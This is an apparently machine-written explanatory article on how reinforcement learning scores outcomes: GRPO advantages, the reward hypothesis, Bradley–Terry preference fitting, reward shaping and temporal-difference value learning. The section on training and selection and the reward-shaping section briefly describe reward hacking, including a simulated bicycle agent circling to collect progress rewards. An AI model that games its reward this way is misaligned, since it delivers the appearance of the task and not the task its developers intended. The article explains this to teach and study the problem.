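# Automated judges in machine learning: how a learning system tells which of two outcomes is better

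## What trial-and-error learning needs from a judge

In machine learning, an automated judge is a program or trained model that scores what a learning system produces, or picks the better of two attempts, without a person looking at each one. Developers use these judges mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for how well the action went, and shifts towards the kinds of action that scored higher. Programs have learned backgammon and Go this way. More recently, developers have applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots, especially on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can often check the result.

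The judge has to be automatic because trial and error produces far too many attempts for people to mark. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on about 144,000 mathematics questions and had it write 64 answers to each question they sampled. A single pass through such a set would yield more than nine million answers. The judge's marks determine what the model learns, even when they are wrong.

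### Trying, judging, adjusting

Barto, one of the founders of the field, described in 1995 how the system tries alternatives, compares their scores, and favours the better ones.

Suppose a developer has a language model answer the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" eight times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities that it computes. One attempt ends in the right answer, 24, and the other seven end in wrong answers, such as 18 or 20. A checking program compares each final number with 24 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make text like the successful attempt more probable and text like the failures less probable. Training continues with another problem and eventually returns to this one.

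The *policy* is the learner's rule for acting, which training changes. In the example, it is the probabilities with which the model writes one continuation or another. An *outcome* is what one trial produces, here a complete answer with its reasoning. The *reward* is the number the judge gives, here 1 or 0. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trial. In a task with many steps, rewards may arrive along the way, and later ones usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. Each answer about the divisors of 360 receives one reward, at its end, so the reward and return are equal.

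The *advantage* is how much better a trial did than the learner's average in the same situation. A score is hard to use without this comparison, because 0.6 is a good result on a problem where the learner usually gets 0.2 but a poor one where it usually gets 0.9. In the example, the average is one success in eight, or 0.125, so the successful answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of -0.125.

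### Grading compared with instruction

The checking program holds the number 24, but the model never receives it. The training program receives only a row of eight marks. Textbooks call this evaluative feedback. It depends on what the learner did and indicates how good that was, but not whether something better was possible. Instructive feedback, by contrast, gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did.

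Learning from labelled examples is instructive. A labelled example pairs the problem with the answer "24", and training raises the probability of "24" without the model attempting the problem. Learning from demonstrations is also instructive, but the instruction is more detailed. A person or another model writes out the factorisation of 360 and the multiplication that follows, and the model learns to reproduce the solution token by token.

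A judge therefore needs much less knowledge than a teacher. It doesn't need a right answer, only a way to tell which of two attempts is better. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, and so tell a won game from a lost one, even if they can't play well enough to achieve it.

The drawback is that the learner has to come up with the better attempt itself. If all eight answers about 360 are wrong, the marks give no hint that the right answer is 24, which a labelled example would have supplied. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on learning from expert solutions, identifies this as a critical difficulty for methods that reward only the final answer, because the model may never produce a correct solution to a hard problem.

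Developers often combine the two kinds of feedback for this reason. The DeepSeekMath team first trained its model on 776,000 examples that paired problems with worked solutions, then used trial and error. Trial and error raised the share of correct answers from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder, competition-level set. Because the model had already learned from worked solutions, these gains do not show how well trial and error would have worked alone. A later model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is closer to that case. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek skipped the worked solutions and trained the model only on rule-based rewards, though it started from a large model that had already learned from a great deal of text.

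### Group-relative policy optimisation

The eight-answer example follows the pattern of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced and much training on checkable problems now uses. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected return (a value function). GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.

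For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation: the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful answer gets 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squared distances arrives at +2.47 and −0.35.)

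| Answers accepted, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

A success gets a large advantage when successes are rare. Once the model gets six of eight right, each success gets only +0.58, while each of the two failures gets a negative advantage of larger size. If the judge accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines the advantage as zero in that case, so the model learns nothing from the group.

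In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the answer's advantage. If an attempt factorises 360 correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong, training therefore makes the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. DeepSeekMath also tests a variant in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its step onwards. Both versions limit how far one update can move the policy and use a penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model.

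Dividing by the standard deviation affects which problems the model learns from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for pass/fail rewards, leaving aside the limit and the penalty. Each answer has a direction in which moving the parameters makes that answer more probable. The update from one problem equals the average direction of the accepted answers minus the average direction of the rejected ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G, where k of the group's G answers are accepted. This multiplier equals the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 for one success, reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four, and is zero when all the answers pass or all fail. An evenly split group therefore has a larger multiplier than a group with one success, even though the lone success has the largest advantage in the table.

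Unanimous groups are common. Using one model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had only successes or only failures on record for 11.2% of the problems, which suggests that a larger group would not help with those. These figures are for a fixed model. During training, the share of unanimous groups changes, and it rises as the model masters more of its problems. The training method *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and draws further problems to replace them.

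Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that a given improvement counts more than twice as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The extra weight helped in a simulation of 6,000 problems, where the quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each "policy" in the simulation was a single adjustable probability, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

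GRPO can also work with very little information from a judge. With two answers in the group, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, the advantage reduces to the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the better answer gets +1 and the worse gets −1, whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 90 and 40. For larger groups marked pass/fail, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the update is an average, with positive weights, over all pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. A group of eight answers has seven such pairs if one is accepted and twelve if six are. The distances between rewards matter only when the group has more than two answers and the judge gives finer marks than pass and fail.

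Pairs may even be enough in practice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the paper that proposed two-answer groups found that they match or beat groups of sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. But a pair is less likely than a larger group to contain both a right and a wrong answer. On a problem with a 5% success rate, about one in ten pairs contains both, compared with about one in three groups of eight.

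### What "without human labels" means

Developers often describe this kind of training as learning without human labels. That is true of the verdict on each trial, since no person read the eight answers about 360, but a person did at some point supply the correct answer, 24.

The same holds for other automatic verdicts. People normally write the reference answers that a mathematics checker uses, the tests that a code checker runs, and the schema that a checker for structured output applies. Where the judge is a trained model, people have usually supplied the comparisons it learned from or the rubric, a list of weighted criteria, that it applies. People also decide what counts as a match, including whether rounding is acceptable. For one of its mathematics tests, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) specifies a grader that extracts the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers as needed, parses expressions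 with the algebra library SymPy, and compares the result with the known answer.

If people write reference answers instead of marking each trial, their work grows with the number of problems rather than the number of trials, because one reference answer can be used to check every attempt at a problem. This saving is a large part of the appeal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on the results of automatic checks.

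Human input to a judge can be indirect and easy to miss. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving anything. The reward still relied on an outside standard, because it depended on whether the model's judgement agreed with a correctness label, which a rule-based program had produced by comparing the solution with a reference answer. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the full model that followed R1-Zero, combined rule-based rewards with rewards from models of human preference, to make it more helpful and safer.

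### Training, selecting and measuring

The same program can serve as a judge both in training and outside it, so its uses are easy to confuse. In training, its verdicts change the policy. When a finished model answers a question, the judge may choose which of several candidate answers the user sees, without changing the model. When developers measure a finished system, they combine the judge's verdicts into a score, which changes neither the model nor its answers.

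A judge can help train a model, measure its performance, or select among its candidate answers. Developers choose the problems for training and measurement, so they can choose ones with known answers. A user's question normally comes without a known answer, so a judge that selects among candidates has to use other information. Chen and colleagues used judges in all three ways. During training, a program compared outputs with reference answers. After training, a majority vote incorporated the models' own verdicts on their candidate answers. To measure performance, the researchers scored accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaged over sixteen answers per problem.

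Comparisons between systems go wrong when they mix scores for single answers with scores for answers selected from several candidates. The results table in DeepSeekMath separates the two by marking the scores that other models reached by a majority vote among 32 candidates. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but Bay and Yearick note that the benefit of choosing among them levels off because a single model's answers tend to agree with each other, even when they are wrong.

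Some practices combine selection among finished answers with training. At one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, the model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek added the best to a set of about 800,000 examples for further training. The judge's verdicts therefore affect the model's parameters, and so do its mistakes. In any kind of training, such mistakes can compound because answers that a faulty judge wrongly accepts become more probable, and the policy may drift towards them (reward hacking). If the developers then evaluate the model with the same judge, its score rises as the problem gets worse.

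## How a ranking of outcomes becomes a single number

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score them. Someone grading proofs may be sure that a short correct proof is better than a long correct one, and that both are better than a wrong one, without knowing whether to score them 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 99 and 0. Most reinforcement learning methods require numerical scores. Whether suitable scores exist depends on whether the comparisons are consistent with one another, and choosing 3, 2, 1 over 100, 99, 0 can change what the learner does.

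### When order is enough

A *preference ordering* is a set of verdicts of the form "A is at least as good as B". It is complete if it has a verdict for every pair of outcomes. A pair with verdicts in both directions is a tie. The ordering is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. The ordering of numbers by size is complete and transitive, so scores cannot reproduce a ranking that lacks either property.

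For a finite list of outcomes, the two properties are also sufficient. Each outcome's score can be the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. The wrong proof gets 1, the long one 2 and the short one 3, though any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. When outcomes vary continuously, the two properties are not always sufficient. For example, a designer might rank cars by safety and use speed only to break ties. Each level of safety would then need its own interval on the number line to hold all the speeds at that level, but a continuous safety scale has too many levels for each to have a separate interval.

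A ranking alone is enough to pick the best of several finished answers. It is also enough for group-relative training with two answers per group, where the update depends only on which answer scored higher.

### Why gambles need more than order

A policy rarely leads to one certain outcome. A language model draws its tokens at random, and a robot's wheels sometimes slip. Choosing between policies therefore means choosing between gambles, and a ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to make that choice.

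Suppose one policy always earns a score of 1, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The second policy averages 1.5, so a learner that maximises its average score chooses it. Replacing each score with its square root keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second policy then averages only 0.87 (half of 1.73), so the learner chooses the first policy, which still averages 1.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an average score can represent someone's preferences between gambles. They gave four axioms:

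- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails to the same coin with B on heads, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

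Preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score so that ranking gambles by their average score matches the preferences. Only the score's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Taking the square root of every score changes more than the zero point and unit, so the new scores represent different preferences over gambles.

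Continuity also suggests a way to measure utility. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of the middle outcome is the chance of the best outcome that makes a gamble between the two exactly as good as the middle one. In the example, someone who needs at least a one-in-three chance of 3 to give up a sure 1 values outcomes by their raw scores, while someone who needs at least a 58% chance values them by their square roots.

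### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning usually also assumes that the number can be split into rewards received over time and added up. Richard Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) turned each phrase of the hypothesis into a premise.

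In one formal version of the reward hypothesis, goals are preferences between gambles over *histories*, where a history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. One policy is better than another if it leads to a better gamble over histories of every length beyond some point. The sum of rewards may discount later rewards by a factor that can differ from step to step, so it covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely. The reward may come from the agent's own observations or from a designer who sees more. The hypothesis is that, for any goal, some choice of reward and discount ranks the policies exactly as the goal does.

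The four axioms almost guarantee this. They supply a utility for each history, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that the step brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. Most of the theory assumes a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about time. Take any two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The difference in utility between them must change by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor, between 0 and 1, is the discount. In symbols,

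u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the step, h is the history that follows it, r is the reward and γ is the discount. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they have published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

The square-root example satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth. Suppose utility is the square root of the total score, and an opening step adds 1 to the score. Without that step, scoring 3 later is worth 1.73 more than scoring 0 later. With it, the difference is √4 − √1, or 1, so the step multiplies the difference by 0.58. For later scores of 1 and 0, the step shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.41, a factor of 0.41. No single discount fits both cases, but a reward that could also depend on the running total would solve the problem.

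This fifth axiom matters less when a checker marks a language model's answer once, at the end. The mark can depend on the whole history, so the first four axioms are enough.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is to keep moving across a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward that depends only on the current square and the current move can make the four straight-line policies better than all the others. A reward that also depended on the previous move could be higher when the agent repeats that move.

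A smaller task of theirs shows the difficulty more clearly. An agent alternates between two rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. The designer accepts the two policies that press different colours in the two rooms and rejects the two that press the same colour in both. Suppose the accepted policies each earn the highest possible return, V. Between them they press each button once in each room, as do the two rejected policies, so the rejected policies' returns must also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and the reward fails to separate the bad policies from the good ones. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. The choice in the first room reverses which button is better in the second, but a discount can only shrink the difference between the buttons.

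Abel and colleagues also describe a designer who insists on a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish a policy that complies from one that doesn't, because the agent behaves identically under both. This counterexample is weaker, since the designer seems to gain nothing from the distinction. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by ranking policies only by the histories they produce.

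Tasks that no reward can express do not seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, and ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose policies at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The team also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, which is a problem for designers who don't know where the agent will operate.

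Other objections concern the original four axioms. The completeness axiom excludes goods that people can't compare. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will choose the apple if a small coin is added to it, but someone torn between justice and mercy may still be torn after one option is slightly improved. A score has to rate the two options as equal or rate one higher. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve incomparable goods or goods without a common measure.

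A single number can represent the trade-offs among several objectives if the designer can rank all the relevant gambles in line with the axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Such a ranking would allow one number to represent these trade-offs, though that number may be hard to find.

Limits cause more trouble because they can make preferences violate independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping average damage at or below 1. Plan A delivers four parcels with damage 1, and plan B delivers six with damage 2. A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the garage. A then averages two parcels with damage 0.5, and B averages three with damage 1. Both respect the limit, so B is better because it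 delivers more. The preference has reversed even though the coin flip was added to both plans in the same way, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that such goals can also violate continuity.

One response is to keep several scores. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state). But one policy can then be better than another on one dimension and worse on a different one, so the learner needs another rule for choosing between them.

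In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, with aversion to risk, or with requirements about what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which covers only goals that obey the axioms. The remaining dispute is whether a goal that breaks an axiom is a real goal or a confused one. It is reasonable to call cyclical goals confused, but much less convincing to say the same of a limit on average damage, which is an ordinary engineering requirement.

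### Turning comparisons into scores

Even when a suitable score exists, someone has to find it. Developers of language models commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit scores to many such choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the model gives the probability that A wins as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

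Two outcomes with equal scores each have a 50% win rate. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a win rate of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, means a gap of ln 3, about 1.1. Adding 5 to every score leaves the win rates unchanged because they depend only on the gaps.

To fit the scores, a program minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)) over all recorded comparisons, where r is an outcome's score. A comparison adds 0.29 to the sum if the winner's score is 1.1 higher than the loser's, and 1.39 if it is 1.1 lower. The same method can train a reward model, which is a network that scores answers nobody has compared.

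The model assumes that, for any three outcomes, two of the pairwise win rates determine the third. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each pair's scores differ by ln 3, so A's score exceeds C's by 2 ln 3 and A must beat C 90% of the time. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the general formula. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

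Gaps between scores in the Bradley–Terry model also reflect how often judges disagree, whereas gaps in utility reflect how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6 if 99% of people slightly prefer one greeting to another, but only 1.1 if 75% strongly prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. A learner that maximises the average score nevertheless uses these gaps as if they were utilities to weigh one probability against another, so it would accept a lower chance of the safe answer in return for a better chance of the popular greeting.

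Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the other candidates. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, and it can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most judges prefer A.

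Without C, A would have ranked above B, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the pool. This matters in practice because language models often write many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-copies, which depends on chance in sampling, can shift the scores.

### Cyclic preferences

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's ranking is consistent. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a classic example with three equal groups of judges:

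| Share of judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the judges prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average 50%. If the data cover the three pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry model gives every answer the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the real split is always two thirds to one third. Training a learner on these scores therefore doesn't favour any of the three answers.

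The result is worse if the data leave out a pair. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, the scores in each pair differ by ln 2. The model then ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when in fact A loses to C two thirds of the time. If the comparison of A and B is missing instead, B ranks first, so the answer the learner favours depends on which pairs the developer chose.

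A single judge who uses several criteria can also produce cycles, because different criteria may decide different comparisons (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012). *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote among three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It tried every trio from six metrics and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, which doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) is a better guide to how much cycles matter in choosing an answer. In 73.8% of samples of 64 answers, the answer with the highest average win rate also beat each of the others head to head. In those cases, the methods the paper compared all picked the same answer.

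Some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the comparisons directly instead of scores. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, a model takes both answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers the first. Training looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, this policy gives A, B and C with equal probability. A policy that always answered A would earn the same Bradley–Terry score, but it would lose two thirds of the time to one that always answered C. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that an unbeaten mixture of answers always exists, with or without a cycle.

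The drawback is that the same question gets different answers at random. To avoid this, Pásztor and colleagues use two policies in turn. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give one judges would prefer. In the cycle, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so a user who keeps asking for an improvement soon sees all three. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from the current answer and moves towards ones that judges prefer to it, using a network of weighted comparisons.

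### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to the score of every finished trial. Adding a constant to every step can change the best policy if trials can differ in length, because a positive constant rewards the agent for taking longer.

Developers often want to add rewards because the original one comes too rarely to learn from. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In an early case of reward hacking, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward on the half of each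 circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which an agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. If the agent takes three steps forward and three back, it gets 9 points in bonuses and loses 6, for a net gain of 3. With no discounting, it can repeat this until it has collected more than the reward for reaching the goal.

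The remedy is to charge for retreat what the agent earned for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a *potential* Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and add to each step from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trial, nearly everything cancels. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. If the potential is zero wherever a trial can end, the added rewards come to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every route from the same start gets the same total, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment.

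The guarantee doesn't cover how the agent learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids with a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. In 20 runs with a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat, none of the agents learned the task, and almost all their final attempts went in loops. Potentials removed the incentive to loop, but the results depended on the potential. By the end of training, agents with the wider of two fields of view and no added rewards got past the lava 76% of the time. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised this to 93%, while one based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, brought no clear benefit.

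The straight-line potential also led more agents into the lava early in training, in 53% of attempts compared with 23% without it. The potential was negative everywhere except where a trial ended, and stepping into the lava ended the trial. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 at once, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The added rewards came to the same total over the whole trial either way, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate gain. Even the shortest-path potential could do harm. On the grid without lava, with the narrower view, 3 of 10 agents that used it never learned, whereas all 10 without added rewards did. The researchers could not establish why.

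Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several standard algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of future return. A good potential is therefore a good guess at how well the agent can still do from each state. If the guess were exactly right, the best action in every state would earn zero on average once these rewards were added, and every worse action would earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

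## Value functions, which judge before the outcome is known

When a chess program loses at move 60, the decisive mistake may have come at move 23. The result is one number for the whole game, so it doesn't show where the mistake was. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this the *credit-assignment problem*. The problem is how to divide the credit for a success, or the blame for a failure, among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. All the methods in *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, are in some sense attempts to solve this problem.

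A learning system can give every decision the same share of the credit, as basic GRPO does with the tokens of an answer. Over many games this can work, because good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. But each win also rewards the winner's bad moves, so the learner needs many games to tell good moves from bad ones. It can learn from fewer games if something judges each position along the way, as the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell do. A *value function* is a judge of this kind that a program learns from experience.

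### State values and action values

The value of a state, v(s), is the average return that a learner collects if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the average return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference q(s, a) − v(s) is the action's advantage.

Suppose a win earns 1, any other result earns 0, and there is no discounting. The value of a position is then the probability of winning from it. Suppose a program in a given position plays move A 70% of the time and wins 80% of those games. It plays move B the other 30% and wins 30% of those games. The two action values are 0.8 and 0.3, and the value of the position is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65. Move A has an advantage of +0.15 and move B has an advantage of −0.35. These numbers depend on the policy as well as the board, so if the program stops playing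 B, the value of the position rises to 0.8.

The calculation is a simple case of the *Bellman equation*, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over all actions, next states and rewards. So the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

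Sutton and Barto use a small grid to show how value differs from reward. An agent moves at random over 25 squares and loses 1 point whenever it bumps into the edge. Every move from one special square earns 10 points and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Every move from another earns 5 and takes it to a square nearer the middle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first special square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent will probably bump into the edge soon after landing. The landing square has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8. The second special square has a value of 5.3, more than its reward, because the agent may well reach a special square again.

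Rewards define what counts as good, and values predict how much reward is still to come. A chess program that judges moves by value can therefore sacrifice a piece to win the game. More experience can correct a bad value estimate, but if the reward is wrong, even a perfect value function predicts the wrong quantity.

### The temporal-difference error

A learner that knew every probability in the Bellman equation could solve it directly. Most learners don't, but every step they take provides one sample of the quantity in the square brackets. The *temporal-difference error* is the gap between this sample and the learner's current estimate, V(s):

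δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the estimated value is 0.5 for the current state and 0.8 for the next, the discount factor is 0.9, and the step brings no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22. The step went better than estimated, so the learner raises the first estimate by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is one tenth, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.522.

Now suppose the next step ends the game with a reward of 1. Its error is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. The return from the first state was 0.9, because the reward came one step later and was discounted by 0.9, so the original estimate of 0.5 was 0.4 too low. With the second error discounted in the same way, the two errors add up to that shortfall, since 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.4. In any trial, if the estimates stay fixed until the end, the discounted errors add up to the return minus the first estimate.

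The errors therefore divide the credit or blame for a result among the steps. In the game lost at move 60, the estimated chance of winning might fall from 0.6 to 0.2 at move 23 and then fall gradually to zero. Move 23 would then get most of the blame. A single error can also reflect luck, such as a bad roll of the dice, but if the value estimates are correct, the luck averages out and the average error after an action equals that action's advantage.

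Some neurons in the brain seem to compute a similar error. Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a signal preceded a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead, and fired less than usual if the juice failed to come. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in 1997 that a temporal-difference error would behave the same way. Their interpretation is still influential, but researchers dispute how much it explains. Sutton and Barto cite recordings from 2010 indicating that dopamine signals also carry information relevant to planning, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a theory in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely causes. Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that a temporal-difference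 model can explain such results if it describes the animal's situation in more detail.

### Learning before the end compared with waiting

The alternative, the *Monte Carlo* method, is to wait until a trial ends and then move each estimate towards the return that followed. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a driver who expects to get home in 30 minutes but, after 25 minutes in a traffic jam, expects to need another 25. A temporal-difference learner can start moving the original estimate towards 50 minutes straight away, while a Monte Carlo learner can't correct it until the driver gets home.

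The two methods can also produce different values from the same data. In another of the textbook's examples, a learner has seen eight trials. One started in state A, moved to state B without a reward, and ended with a return of 0. The other seven started in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. Both methods give B a value of 6/8, or 0.75. The Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, because the only trial from A returned 0. The temporal-difference method gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B, which has a value of 0.75.

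The second answer is better if what happens after B doesn't depend on how the learner got there, because that answer uses all eight trials. If the description of B leaves out something that matters, such as damage the agent suffered in A, the first answer may be more accurate. Temporal-difference learning had consistently lower errors in the textbook's test on a random walk through five states, but nobody had proved that it is faster in general. The best method often combines the two, using several real rewards before it relies on an estimate.

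### Checkers, backgammon and chess

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used a form of this idea in the 1950s to teach a computer to play checkers. His program searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. After each full move, it adjusted the weights to bring the earlier position's score closer to the score found by searching ahead from the later position. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

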